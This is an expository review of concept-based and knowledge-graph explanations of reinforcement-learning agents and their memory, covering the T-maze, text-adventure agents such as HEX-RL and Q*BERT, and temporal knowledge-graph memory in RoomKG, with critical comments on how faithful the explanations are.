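# Knowledge-graph and concept-based explanations of reinforcement-learning agents and their memory

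## Agents that act over time, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Engineers have used it to play backgammon and Go, control robots and manage energy storage. On complex problems, the program usually picks its actions with a neural network, and the numbers inside the network have no predefined meaning. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make the behaviour of such programs understandable to people. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to classify them. Saulières sorts them by whether they try to explain a program's overall behaviour, one sequence of steps, or a single action.

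Part of this work explains agents through concepts that people already use, such as "the door is locked", and often arranges those concepts as a graph. The graphs are easy to read, but it is much less clear how well they show what an agent has stored about the past and what it relies on when it acts.

### The basic terms

The *agent* is the program that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, s, a complete description of the situation, and the agent takes an *action*, a. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and returns a *reward*, r, a single number that scores what has just happened. The agent's *policy*, π, is the rule by which it picks its next action. A policy may specify one action for each state or give every action a probability.

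The agent's goal is a large total of reward over time. A *discount*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one: each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ once more. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy:

V(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ), starting from s,

where E stands for the average over chance. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the same quantity with the first move fixed: the agent takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. Where two actions have equal values, the choice between them costs nothing. Where the values lie far apart, someone will want to know why the agent chose as it did.

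### A signal at the start of a corridor

Suppose an agent at the start of a corridor sees a red or green signal. It then walks through ten cells that all look alike and reaches a fork, where it can no longer see the signal. It must turn left if the signal was red and right if it was green. A correct turn earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The reward arrives eleven steps after the start, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the starting position is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, to an agent that always turns correctly.

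This task, called a T-maze, dates from 2001 and is still in use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, Bakker placed a "road sign" at the start and let the agent see only a three-digit code: 011 or 110 at the sign, 101 throughout the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The rewards of 1 and 0 belong to a later version, the Passive T-Maze, which *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes.

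The state at the fork includes the colour of the signal, since the colour decides which turn earns the reward. But the agent receives only an *observation*, o, which is the same at the fork after red as after green. This is *partial observability*, where the agent sees part of the state and must remember the rest. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as partially observable when the current observation and action are not enough to predict the next observation and reward, and the earlier history improves the prediction.

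At the fork after red, Q is 1 for left and 0 for right, and after green the values are reversed. An agent with no memory cannot tell the two forks apart, so if the colours are equally likely, it earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, and more training will not help. In *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013) call a policy that looks only at the latest observation "reactive", and they cite a proof that the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. Keeping the last few observations does not help either if the corridor is longer than the window.

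The agent needs a *memory state*, m, which it carries from one step to the next. Tao and colleagues write the update as m_t = μ(o_t, a_t, m_{t−1}), where the function μ combines the new observation, the action and the old memory into a new memory. The memory may consist of numbers inside a network or of an explicit store of facts. Bakker tested agents close to each kind. One used an LSTM, a recurrent network (one that feeds its past activity back into itself) with special cells for holding information over long gaps. Another used a lookup table and a single memory bit that the agent could switch on and off. The LSTM agent learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 cells, while the memory-bit agent did worst of the three systems compared. The single bit is easier to read than the LSTM, because nobody can say in advance which of the LSTM's cells will hold the colour. Bakker's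 guess is that the memory-bit agent did worst because it had no gradient (a calculation of how past events affected performance) to guide its learning, so the result does not establish that readable memory is weak.

The corridor is useful for studying explanations because the correct answer is known. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) quantifies the memory required. With R possible signals, memory must carry log₂R bits as far as the junction and nothing afterwards, so two colours need one bit. Every trained network that met the paper's standard for solving the task carried at least that much along the corridor. In that experiment, the first observation also contained a texture irrelevant to the turn, and an agent that remembered both the texture and the signal could still turn correctly every time. An account of its memory that listed the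 texture would correctly describe what the agent stores but wrongly explain why it turns left. Formal measures of reliance are meant to capture this difference.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harder version of the T-Maze, the Endless T-Maze, in which the agent must also discard obsolete cues as new ones arrive. To explain why the agent turned a particular way, we have to say which of several remembered cues still applies.

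### Concepts, triples and knowledge graphs

A *concept* is a property of a situation, or of the agent's own behaviour, that a person can name and check. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats a concept as a yes-or-no function of the state, c(s) = 1 or 0. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) allows more than two answers, so "the number of empty targets" in a puzzle is one concept with classes one to four.

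In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) define a concept more strictly. It must come from human knowledge of the task, bear on the agent's goal, and apply across many situations. In chess, they accept "king safety" but reject "Knight in A4", which by itself has no relation to winning. The yes-or-no definition would allow the knight's position. The stricter definition keeps irrelevant details out of explanations, but someone has to judge in advance what bears on the goal, and that judgement may not match what the agent learned.

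In the corridor, "the signal was red" is a concept under any of these definitions. It is a function of the state, but once the agent has left the start, it is no longer a function of the observation. A system that computes concepts only from the current observation will therefore miss the only concept that matters at the fork.

A *triple* is one fact, written (subject, relation, object), such as (key, opens, door). A *knowledge graph* is a set of such facts, in which things are the nodes and relations are labelled links between them. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, warn that the definition is contentious and adopt a broad one: a graph of data meant to "accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world". They note that unknown facts can be left out of a graph, so an agent that has not yet seen the signal has no triple about its colour. They also note that triples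 suit simple statements ("Santiago is the capital of Chile"), while general ones ("all capitals are cities") need something more expressive, such as rules. An agent can store "the signal was red" as a triple, but "after red, turn left" is a rule, and in most agents it is in the policy, outside the graph. A complete list of the agent's facts would therefore only partly explain why it turned left.

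### Three graphs of the same corridor

At least three different things go by the name of a graph in this literature, and it is easy to take one for another.

A knowledge graph in an agent's memory contains facts about the world. Halfway along the corridor, after a red signal, it might consist of (agent, in, cell 5), (cell 5, leads to, cell 6) and (signal, showed, red). One step later the agent replaces the first triple with (agent, in, cell 6) and keeps the last. The links are relations between things, so following them does not mean moving forward in time. A knowledge graph can also represent the environment's hidden state or a single observation. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2024), in *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment*, built a world of rooms in which the full hidden state is a knowledge graph, each observation is a fragment of five or six triples,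 and some of the agents store triples as their memory. In the corridor, the graph of the hidden state contains the signal's colour throughout, the observation at cell 5 does not, and the memory contains it only if the agent kept it.

An observer builds a *policy graph* from an agent's recorded behaviour. Its nodes are descriptions of situations, and its links are actions with their observed frequencies. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), which builds on work by Hayes and Shah (2017), labels each link with the probability that the agent takes that action and reaches that next situation. For the corridor, an observer might choose the descriptions "at the signal, red", "at the signal, green", "in the corridor" and "at the fork". Going forward from either signal node leads to the corridor node. Going forward from the corridor node leads back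 to the same node nine times in ten and to the fork once in ten. If red and green are equally common, the agent goes left at the fork half the time and right the other half.

That graph is accurate, but it makes a flawless agent look as if it chooses at random. If the observer replaces "at the fork" with "at the fork, signal was red" and "at the fork, signal was green", each fork has only one exit and the apparent randomness disappears, even though the agent hasn't changed. An agent's memory shows up in a policy graph only if the observer includes the remembered fact in the descriptions.

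The remaining kind of graph is a finite-state machine that maps the memory itself. Its nodes are memory states, and its links are the observations that move the agent from one state to another. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from trained recurrent networks. The memory of these networks is hard to interpret because it is a long list of continuous numbers that change through complicated gates, but they suspect that the numbers often track a few discrete concepts. Four memory states are enough for the corridor: "walk, after red", "walk, after green", "turn left" and "turn right". A red signal puts the agent in "walk, after red", each look-alike cell leaves it there, and the sight of the fork moves it to "turn left". The two walking states produce identical behaviour along the corridor, and the difference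 between them is the one bit that the task requires the agent to remember. A machine extracted from a real network would not come with these names, so a person would have to work out, for example, that state 1 means red.

The term "policy graph" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Meuleau and colleagues use it for a machine of this last kind, with actions on the nodes and observations on the links, but in work on explanation it has come to mean the graph of recorded behaviour. The two can look alike when drawn. Anyone who can watch the agent can draw the graph of its behaviour, but Koul and colleagues needed access to the network's internals to get their machine.

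### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

One can explain why a classifier labelled a photograph as a certain bird by pointing to something in the photograph, such as the colour of a wing. The agent's turn at the fork cannot be explained this way, because its current input is the same whether it is about to turn left or right. The reason for the turn lies eleven steps earlier and affects the agent's choice only through its memory state.

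Rewards can also come long after the actions that make them possible. In the text adventure *Zork*, the player earns nothing for picking up a lamp early on but needs it much later to get through a dark place. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) use this case to argue for two kinds of explanation. One lists the facts that most influenced the current choice, and the other draws on the whole game to show which later steps made an action necessary. Raman and colleagues face the same difficulty when they choose concepts, because a door's location is useful to an agent only if the agent can first get the key. A concept can therefore seem unused when a person inspects it and still be essential to the plan.

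Das and colleagues concede that their definition does not cover such cases. A pawn move that prepares a capture two moves later may have no concept attached to it, and they leave this problem to future work. They also point out that some concepts, such as "rotate wrist" for a robot, describe a stretch of movement rather than a single step.

Some concepts describe the agent's own future actions. Bush and colleagues study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. One of their concepts labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. The correct label can't be read from the board. It is known only after the episode ends, and it can change with every move. Classifiers have no equivalent concept, because their outputs don't affect their later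 inputs.

The same problem arises on a small scale in the corridor. If the agent never errs, "the signal was red" and "the agent will turn left" are true in exactly the same episodes. A researcher who finds a trace inside the network that matches one will find that it matches the other equally well, and can't tell from recordings of successful runs whether it is a memory of the signal or a plan to turn.

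### Four approaches and three disputes

Researchers have taken four broad approaches to explaining agents. Peng and colleagues have the agent act from a readable knowledge graph, so people can inspect the facts behind a choice. Raman and colleagues work with agents that decide through a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts between what the agent sees and what it does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat the agent as a black box and build a graph from its behaviour. Bush and colleagues, like Koul and colleagues, extract concepts or memory states from a trained network's internal activity.

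The choice between them is partly practical. Only someone who builds the agent can give it a readable graph or a bottleneck, and an outside auditor may have only recordings. The choice also depends on how one answers three disputed questions.

One question is whether the explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they describe what actually determines the agent's behaviour. An agent may store (signal, showed, red) in a legible graph but choose which way to turn using another trace of the signal elsewhere in the network. Another question is whether human concepts are enough. A trained agent may not divide the world as people do, and Koul and colleagues accept that some networks will have no compact description in discrete states. The last question is whether people benefit. Das and colleagues report that users performed a task significantly better after seeing their explanations, but Gimenez-Abalos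 and colleagues observe that more reliable explanations tend to be harder to understand. The most reliable account of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the account people find easiest may mislead them.

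## Agents that act from a knowledge graph people can read

If an agent's only record of the world is a list of triples, and it uses that list to choose every action, a person can read the list to find out what the agent had stored when it acted. This avoids training a second model to guess at the contents of a network, which it might get wrong. Mistakes are also easier to locate. If the corridor agent turns the wrong way after a red signal, the fault is in its memory if the graph contains (signal, showed, green), and in its policy if the graph contains the right colour. Peng and colleagues call an agent built on this principle "inherently explainable".

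The argument is strong if the agent acts only from the graph, but most of the agents that researchers have built this way also use other input.

Nearly all of these agents play text adventures, in which a program describes a scene in prose and the player types commands. The player sees one room at a time, has to remember the others, and can type an enormous number of possible commands. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) calculate in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* that *Zork I*, with a vocabulary of 697 words and commands of up to five words, allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ commands at every step. Their agent, KG-A2C, picks one of 237 templates, such as "put _ in _", and fills in the blanks, which reduces the number to about 115 million. Its knowledge graph reduces the number further, because the agent may fill a blank only with something in the graph,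 apart from a few words added at random in case it needs an object it has never encountered.

This restriction, the "graph mask", means that the graph directly limits what the agent can do. If the agent leaves a lamp behind and its graph has no entry for a lamp, the missing entry largely explains why. But the mask explains only why some commands were unavailable. A neural network chooses among the remaining commands, with the graph as one of its inputs.

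### Where the triples come from

KG-A2C builds its triples using OpenIE, a general-purpose program that extracts subjects, relations and objects from sentences, and hand-written rules that cover what OpenIE misses. Under one rule, KG-A2C types "examine" followed by each noun and adjective in a description. It treats the words the game accepts as objects and links each one to the current room or, if the player is carrying it, to a node called "you". Another rule records movement, so going down from the kitchen adds (kitchen, down, cellar). The resulting triples are readable but rough. At the start of *Zork*, the list of objects includes "boarded", "small" and "white" as well as "mailbox" and "door", and in a published transcript the agent tries to "open white".

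In *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020) replaced most of the rules with a language model that answers questions. At every step, their agent Q\*BERT queries the model about where it is, what is around it, what it is carrying and what attributes each object has. Simple rules turn the answers into triples such as (kitchen, has, lamp), (you, have, sword) and (egg, is, treasure). They trained the model on 221,453 questions with answers taken from the game engines, excluding the games used to test the agent.

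The model often answered incorrectly on those games, giving exactly the right answer 64% of the time in *Pentari*, 40% in *Zork* and 8% in *Deephome*. A graph made from such answers is readable but unreliable as a description of the game. It can still be a good explanation of the agent, because a person needs to see the triples the agent acted on, including false ones. The labels, which come from the games' programmers, can also mislead. One sample from the question-and-answer set describes a sheet of paper as "legible" and "animate".

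In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) let the agent learn its own graph. The graph of their agent, GATA, has a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of each of ten relations between every ordered pair of 99 entities, or 98,010 numbers in all. They trained the part that fills in the graph on tasks such as reconstructing the game's text from it. This training does not reward the network for storing "the carrot is sliced" in the slot with that label. Adhikari and colleagues do not expect the graph to be interpretable, and they note that some of the numbers may encode grammar. GATA also recomputes the graph at each step from a recurrent network's activity, so its memory is that activity, a list of unlabelled numbers much like the LSTM's in the corridor.

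Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*, kept readable triples and tried to show which ones mattered. Their agent, SHA-KG, splits its graph into four sub-graphs: the map of visited rooms, the objects in the room, the objects the player is carrying, and facts unconnected to the player. It then computes *attention weights*, numbers that set how much each input contributes to the next layer. When the agent chose the command "lower implement" in one game, the objects in the room had the highest weight. Each sub-graph has many weights, so Xu and colleagues summarized them by adding up the 25 largest. They tried several other summaries and chose this one because it made the process easiest to interpret. This is risky because the summary that makes an agent look most sensible may not be the most accurate.

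### From game text to a sentence

Peng and colleagues combined Q\*BERT's questions with SHA-KG's sub-graphs in an agent called HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning). They wanted to identify individual triples, whereas SHA-KG could identify only large portions of its graph.

At each step, a language model answers questions about the new text, and the program merges the answers into the existing graph. The program also sorts the current facts into four sub-graphs: attributes of objects, things the player has, things in the room, and other information such as locations.

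Neural networks then turn all of this into lists of numbers, or vectors. One network encodes the whole graph as a vector g. Others encode four pieces of text (the room description, the game's last response, the inventory and the previous command) as vectors o₁ to o₄, which together form a matrix o. An initial round of attention combines the text with the graph:

h = tanh( W_o o ⊕ (W_g g + b_g) )

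α = softmax( W₁h + b₁ )

q = g + Σᵢ αᵢ ⊙ oᵢ

Training sets the numbers in each W and b. The symbol ⊕ adds the graph's vector to each of the text vectors, tanh maps every result to a value between −1 and 1, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. The program thus compares each piece of text with the graph, weights it, and adds the weighted text to the graph's vector.

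Another round does the same with the sub-graphs, which have vectors k₁ to k₄:

h′ = tanh( W_k k ⊕ (W_q q + b_q) )

β = softmax( W₂h′ + b₂ )

v = q + Σⱼ βⱼ ⊙ kⱼ

The policy chooses a template and the words to fill it from v, subject to the same graph mask as in KG-A2C.

The program builds the explanation from the weights β. It adds up the weights for each node in a sub-graph, keeps the few nodes with the highest totals and looks up their triples. The equations do not specify how a weight on one position of a sub-graph's vector maps back to a single node, although the choice of triple depends on that mapping. Fixed templates then turn the triples into sentences. For example, (player, has, key) becomes "I have key", and (forest, north, house) becomes "Forest is in the north of house".

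The last equation shows that the graph is not HEX-RL's only record. The vector v contains both the sub-graphs and q, which is made of the full graph and the text, but the explanation covers only the sub-graphs. The text encoders also start each step from their own activity at the previous step, which gives the agent a second memory that people can't read. In the corridor, the agent could therefore rely on a text encoder's memory of the signal instead of the graph's record of it. Even for the inputs that the attention weights cover, researchers disagree about whether the weights are faithful.

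In one example from *Zork*, the agent is up a tree, next to a nest that holds a large egg encrusted with jewels. It takes the egg, and the explanation is "egg is interactable". The agent could not have taken the egg otherwise, but the same is true of opening or throwing it, so the sentence does not explain why the agent chose to take it. *Zork* is a treasure hunt, so (egg, is, treasure), one of the triples Ammanabrolu and colleagues use to illustrate their method, would have been closer to a reason. Peng and colleagues present the example as a success over a baseline that quotes the line about the jewels, but the baseline's answer seems more informative here.

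The method does better when the agent uses a key and the explanation is "I have key. Key is interactable." In both cases the explanation is a precondition of the action, but having a key is informative because players often do not have one, whereas nearly everything the agent handles is interactable.

Peng and colleagues give failure cases of their own. When the agent climbs the tree, the explanation is "tree is interactable", and when it tries to go west in a library's rare books room, the explanation is "I am in the Rare Books now". They trace such failures either to the program extracting facts wrongly or to the real reason not being among the kinds of fact it extracts. The second problem is harder. A reason for going somewhere would usually involve what the agent can do there, which a list of objects, attributes and locations does not include. Better question answering would correct false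 triples but would not add these missing reasons.

### Explaining a whole episode

A precondition for the current command also can't explain why an agent picks up a lamp it will need only much later, so HEX-RL examines complete games. After training, the agent plays 300 games, and HEX-RL saves the text, graph, action, score, explanatory sentence and the agent's estimate of the state's value at every step. It then applies three filters to find the steps that mattered.

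The Bayesian filter starts from the goal and works backwards. For an earlier step A and a later step B, it calculates

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · C(A) / C(B),

where C counts how often a step occurs in the saved games. The result is roughly the share of games with B that also contain A. Every game in which the agent opened the egg was also one in which it took the egg, so P(take egg | open egg) = 1, and the program gives "open egg" as the reason for "take egg". It discards pairs that score below 0.5.

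The formula measures only which steps occur together, although Peng and colleagues describe the result as a chain of causal dependencies. If the agent opens the mailbox at the start of every game, P(open mailbox | open egg) is 1, even though the egg would open just as well if the agent left the mailbox alone. The filter can also miss a real dependency. If the agent can reach a place by three routes and uses each a third of the time, each route scores about 0.33 and the filter drops all three, even though the agent had to take one of them.

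One of the paper's failure cases is of this second kind. The goal was to open a window at the back of the house in *Zork*. The player can reach the window in many ways, so the filter found no essential steps, and the explanation of the whole episode consisted of the single step "open window". Peng and colleagues conclude that the explanations get worse as a game offers more ways to reach the same result. Those are also the games in which a person might most want to know why the agent chose one way over another.

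HEX-RL then filters the steps with CALM, a language model that Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) describe in *Keep CALM and Explore*. They trained it on 426 transcripts of people playing text adventures to predict what a person would type next. HEX-RL gives CALM the text and command from step A and the text from step B, and keeps B if the agent's command at B is among CALM's top 20 suggestions. Peng and colleagues hope this will make the explanations more natural, but a command can be natural without being the agent's reason. If the agent has learned a trick that no human player would try, the filter tends to remove it. CALM's suggestions are also incomplete. In tests by Yao and colleagues, its top 15 included only about 30% of the commands that would have had an effect.

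Another weakness is that the prompt includes the description of the scene at B, so a natural command for that scene will rank highly whatever happened at A. For example, "open egg" is a likely command in front of an egg, whether or not the agent visited a mailbox earlier. The filter therefore tests whether B is a human-like move more than whether A led to it.

The semantic filter keeps a pair of steps if their commands name the same thing, their graphs share an entity or they happen in the same place. It also keeps steps with a reward or an extreme estimated value. This would remove some coincidences, since "open mailbox" and "open egg" name different objects. But the graph accumulates facts throughout the game, so if the program compares whole graphs, two steps from the same game will nearly always share an entity. Of these criteria, only the estimated value comes from what the agent's network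 has learned about which situations are worth reaching.

The filters can also remove necessary steps. In *Library*, where the goal was to take a book from a locked room, the agent unlocked the door with a key, opened it, went in and took the book. The condensed explanation begins with opening the door and leaves out unlocking it, although the method is supposed to find earlier steps of this kind. Peng and colleagues nevertheless present this as an example of the method working, and participants in their studies did prefer explanations that had been through more of the filters.

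Jericho, the software in which these agents play, can save and reload a game, so a researcher could go back, skip a step and check whether a later step is still possible. This intervention would test necessity more directly than co-occurrence does, but it would show only what the game requires, not why the policy selected the action. Any player, for example, has to take the egg before opening it. Taking the egg also earns five points immediately, so the agent may have learned to take it only for the points.

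### Scores and the cost of readability

Many people assume that making an agent explainable lowers its performance. Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with other agents on nine games from Jericho and reported scores as percentages of the maximum. They trained one version of HEX-RL on game points alone and another with an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for adding facts its graph has never contained.

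| Agent | Source of the graph | Average completion | Best completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-A2C | no graph | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| KG-A2C | extraction rules | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| Q\*BERT | question answering | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| HEX-RL, points only | question answering | 27.2% | 33.9% |
| HEX-RL, with bonus | question answering | 28.2% | 35.8% |

HEX-RL with the bonus scored higher on average than the agent without a graph and slightly lower than Q\*BERT. At least on these games, an agent can have a readable graph and sentence-by-sentence explanations without a large drop in its score.

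HEX-RL's advantage over the agent without a graph comes from two games, *Detective* and *Library*. On the other seven, the agent without a graph averages 19.6% and HEX-RL 18.7%. In *Zork*, the agent without a graph scored 27 out of 350 and HEX-RL scored 30.2. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht had already found that KG-A2C levelled off at about 34 points in *Zork* with or without its graph, although it learned slightly faster with one. They also report that, across 28 games, the graph mask raised the score in ten and lowered it in six.

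The gap between HEX-RL and Q\*BERT doesn't measure how much readability lowers scores either, because Q\*BERT also has a readable graph. At most, it measures the effect of the extra attention and sub-graphs. Even that is uncertain, because the averages that Ammanabrolu and colleagues published for Q\*BERT come to about 27% on the same nine games, which would put it behind HEX-RL. The comparison's entries for SHA-KG also look mixed up. The averages are identical to those earlier Q\*BERT figures, and most of the "maximum" scores match the averages that Xu and colleagues reported. If those "maximum" scores are really SHA-KG's averages, it completed about 33% and beat HEX-RL.

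Measuring how much readability hurts performance would require two agents that differ only in whether people can read their memory. The closest comparison comes from GATA, which Adhikari and colleagues tested on computer-generated cooking games against an agent that sees only the current text. In relative terms, GATA scored 24.2% higher with its learned graph of continuous values and 14.9% higher with a graph of discrete facts, which people could read. A third version received the game's true graph, which is also discrete, and scored 81.6% higher. The true graph gave this version an unfair advantage because it reveals the whole state and leaves nothing to remember, but the result still makes it unlikely that discrete facts are a handicap in themselves. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the readable version did worse because its errors accumulated from step to step and because it had to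 round every uncertain relation to true or false. If they are right, the gap comes from filling in the graph badly, and better extraction would reduce it.

All these agents were also weak players, so their scores are limited evidence about stronger ones. When Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten people to try *Zork* for the first time, half reached about 40 points and two reached about 70. General-purpose language models later did somewhat better without any training on the game. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, found that the best of several models from late 2025 scored about 75. Those models used the full transcript of the game instead of a graph, and one of them kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied. *TextQuests* (2025) describes similar lapses in slightly older models, which sometimes acted as if they had an item they had never picked up. An inventory of triples makes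 that mistake easy to spot. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, and nobody in this line of work has measured how much using a readable graph would lower the score of an agent that strong.

A good score also doesn't prove that an agent uses the meanings people see in its graph. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) removed the meaning from a learning agent's text input and found that the agent could still score highly. Such an agent may treat "egg" only as an arbitrary code that tends to precede five points.

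### Changing behaviour by editing the graph

If a graph controls an agent, people should be able to change what the agent does by editing the graph. *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026), a position paper, proposes building agents around this idea. Its graph describes what the agent should and should not do, whereas a graph like HEX-RL's records what the agent has found out about the world.

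The proposal is meant to avoid retraining an agent whenever its requirements change. Suppose a company decides that a robot now needs a supervisor's approval to use a certain tool. Retraining the robot is expensive and makes it hard to tell which changes in behaviour come from the new rule and which are side effects. Under the proposal, someone instead adds the rule to the graph, which the agent consults before every action.

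The graph G has three parts: rules about when an action applies, hard constraints and soft preferences. A constraint C(s, a, G) equals 1 if action a is forbidden in state s and 0 if it is allowed. The policy π proposes probabilities for all actions, and a filter called a shield removes the forbidden ones and rescales the rest:

π̃(a | s, G) ∝ π(a | s, G) if C(s, a, G) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy gives "take egg" a probability of 0.6, "open egg" 0.3 and "go down" 0.1. If someone adds a constraint against opening fragile things, the shield removes "open egg" and the probabilities of the other two rise to about 0.86 and 0.14, with no change to the network. A preference is gentler and subtracts a penalty from the reward: r_G(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a, G), where λ sets how much the preference counts.

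For hard constraints, the shield answers part of the objection to HEX-RL. It blocks every forbidden action regardless of what else is in the network, so the constraint fully explains why the agent did not open the egg. KG-A2C's graph mask works on the same principle. Like the mask, the shield cannot explain why the agent preferred taking the egg to going down, because that choice still comes from the network.

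Preferences offer less certainty. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that the agent may need further training before its behaviour settles under a new preference, and that a strict new constraint may force it into situations where it has little practice. They also see a central risk in grounding failure, where the graph's terms do not match anything the agent can detect. For example, the constraint on fragile things works only if the program has recorded (egg, is, fragile). If the question-answering model misses the word "fragile" in the game's description, a readable rule in the graph will not stop the agent from opening the egg.

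Adding true facts to a graph can also hurt an agent's performance. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, gave an agent everyday knowledge, such as the fact that apples belong in refrigerators, and set it to tidy a kitchen. The knowledge could reduce how much the agent needed to explore, but too much of it often made the agent perform worse. People who edit a graph therefore can't assume that adding a correct and relevant fact will make the agent act more sensibly. Khandelwal and colleagues report no experiments. They say their proposal still needs measurements of whether an agent succeeds after an edit without retraining, whether it respects the new constraints, and how quickly further training restores its performance.

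## Knowledge graphs as an agent's memory

An agent that adds every fact it observes to a graph will eventually run out of room, and some of its facts will go out of date. It then needs rules for which facts to keep, which to discard, and which to trust when two conflict. If people can read the rules as well as the facts, they can find out why the agent no longer has a fact, or why it trusted an old one. The text-adventure agents needed such rules less, because most things in their games stay put until the player moves them.

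### Kinds of memory

Researchers take many of their terms for agent memory from psychology. *Short-term memory* holds what the agent is dealing with now, such as its latest observation, and *long-term memory* holds what it may need later. In the corridor, the observation of cell 5 belongs in short-term memory, but the agent must move the signal's colour into long-term memory before it walks on.

*Episodic memory* records what happened and when ("at step 10, Sarah was in the kitchen"), while *semantic memory* records what is generally true ("the kitchen is next to the living room"). Triples suit semantic memory, since a fact about the layout of a house needs no date. The designer has to attach a time to the triple or give the event its own node to record an episode.

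In *Graph-based Agent Memory*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey memory for agents built on language models and reduce memory management to four operations: write, read, update and delete. They argue that a graph lets an agent record how facts are related, organize them into levels, track how they change over time and retrieve them by following links. But they define a graph so broadly that it includes a plain list, treated as a chain, and a store of vectors, treated as a graph linking every item to every other by similarity. Many memories that count as graphs under this definition have no links that a person could name.

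An episodic memory can also support explanations without being a graph. In *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) saved an agent's past states and actions as a list. From the list they calculated how likely each action was to lead to the goal and how many steps it would take. They then explained a move by its better chance of success than the alternatives. This is easy to understand, but the agent chose its moves from learned action values and did not use the list. A move could therefore have a good record of success that played no part in the agent's choice. The agents below avoid this particular problem because they use their memories to act.

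### A world made of triples

Kim and colleagues built a world of rooms, now called RoomKG, that makes memory both necessary and easy to inspect. Its standard form is a seven-by-seven grid of named rooms. It contains 18 fixed objects, such as a bed and a floor lamp, and 18 moving objects that have people's names. Walls between the rooms open and close on fixed schedules. Nothing happens by chance, so a researcher can replay an episode exactly.

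At each step, the agent sees the exits and contents of its current room and receives a question such as (sarah, at_location, ?). It answers with a room, then moves to a neighbouring room or stays where it is. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so the maximum score for a 100-step episode is 100.

When the agent stores a triple in long-term memory, it attaches three annotations: the step at which it added the fact, the step at which it last accessed the fact, and the number of times it has recalled it. Simple rules use these annotations to manage the memory:

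- To answer a question, the agent can trust the matching fact that it added most recently, used most recently or used most often.
- To explore, it ranks its remembered links between rooms in one of the same three ways, then searches the resulting map for a route to a room it has not visited.
- To forget, once memory is full, it can discard the fact it added earliest, the one it has left unused for longest or the one it has recalled least.

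These options give 27 combinations. An agent that follows one of them is completely traceable, because anyone with the annotated graph can work out the agent's next answer, move and deletion by hand.

### Learning which rule to apply

A fixed rule may suit some situations but not others. In *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026) train a network to pick one rule of each kind at every step. They call the network a meta-policy because it picks the rules that determine the actions.

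Their worked example shows why the choice can matter. At step 12, the agent's long-term memory can hold three facts and is full:

| Fact | Added at step | Last accessed at step | Times recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (sarah, at_location, living) | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| (sarah, at_location, kitchen) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (floorlamp, at_location, attic) | 2 | 9 | 3 |

When the agent is asked where Sarah is, it answers "kitchen" if it relies on the fact it added most recently, and "living" if it relies on the fact it used most recently or most often. If Sarah has moved to the kitchen, only the first answer is right.

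A new fact now arrives, and the agent must delete a stored one. If it deletes the fact it has recalled least, it loses the fact that Sarah is in the kitchen. If it deletes the oldest fact or the one it has left unused for longest, it loses the fact about the floor lamp. But if Sarah has moved, the useless fact is that she is in the living room, and none of the three rules deletes it.

The example also shows a weakness of rules based on use. Each time the agent answers "living", it updates that fact's last access time and increases its recall count, which makes the same answer more likely next time. A new fact starts with few recalls, so the rule that deletes the least-recalled fact tends to remove new information before the agent can use it.

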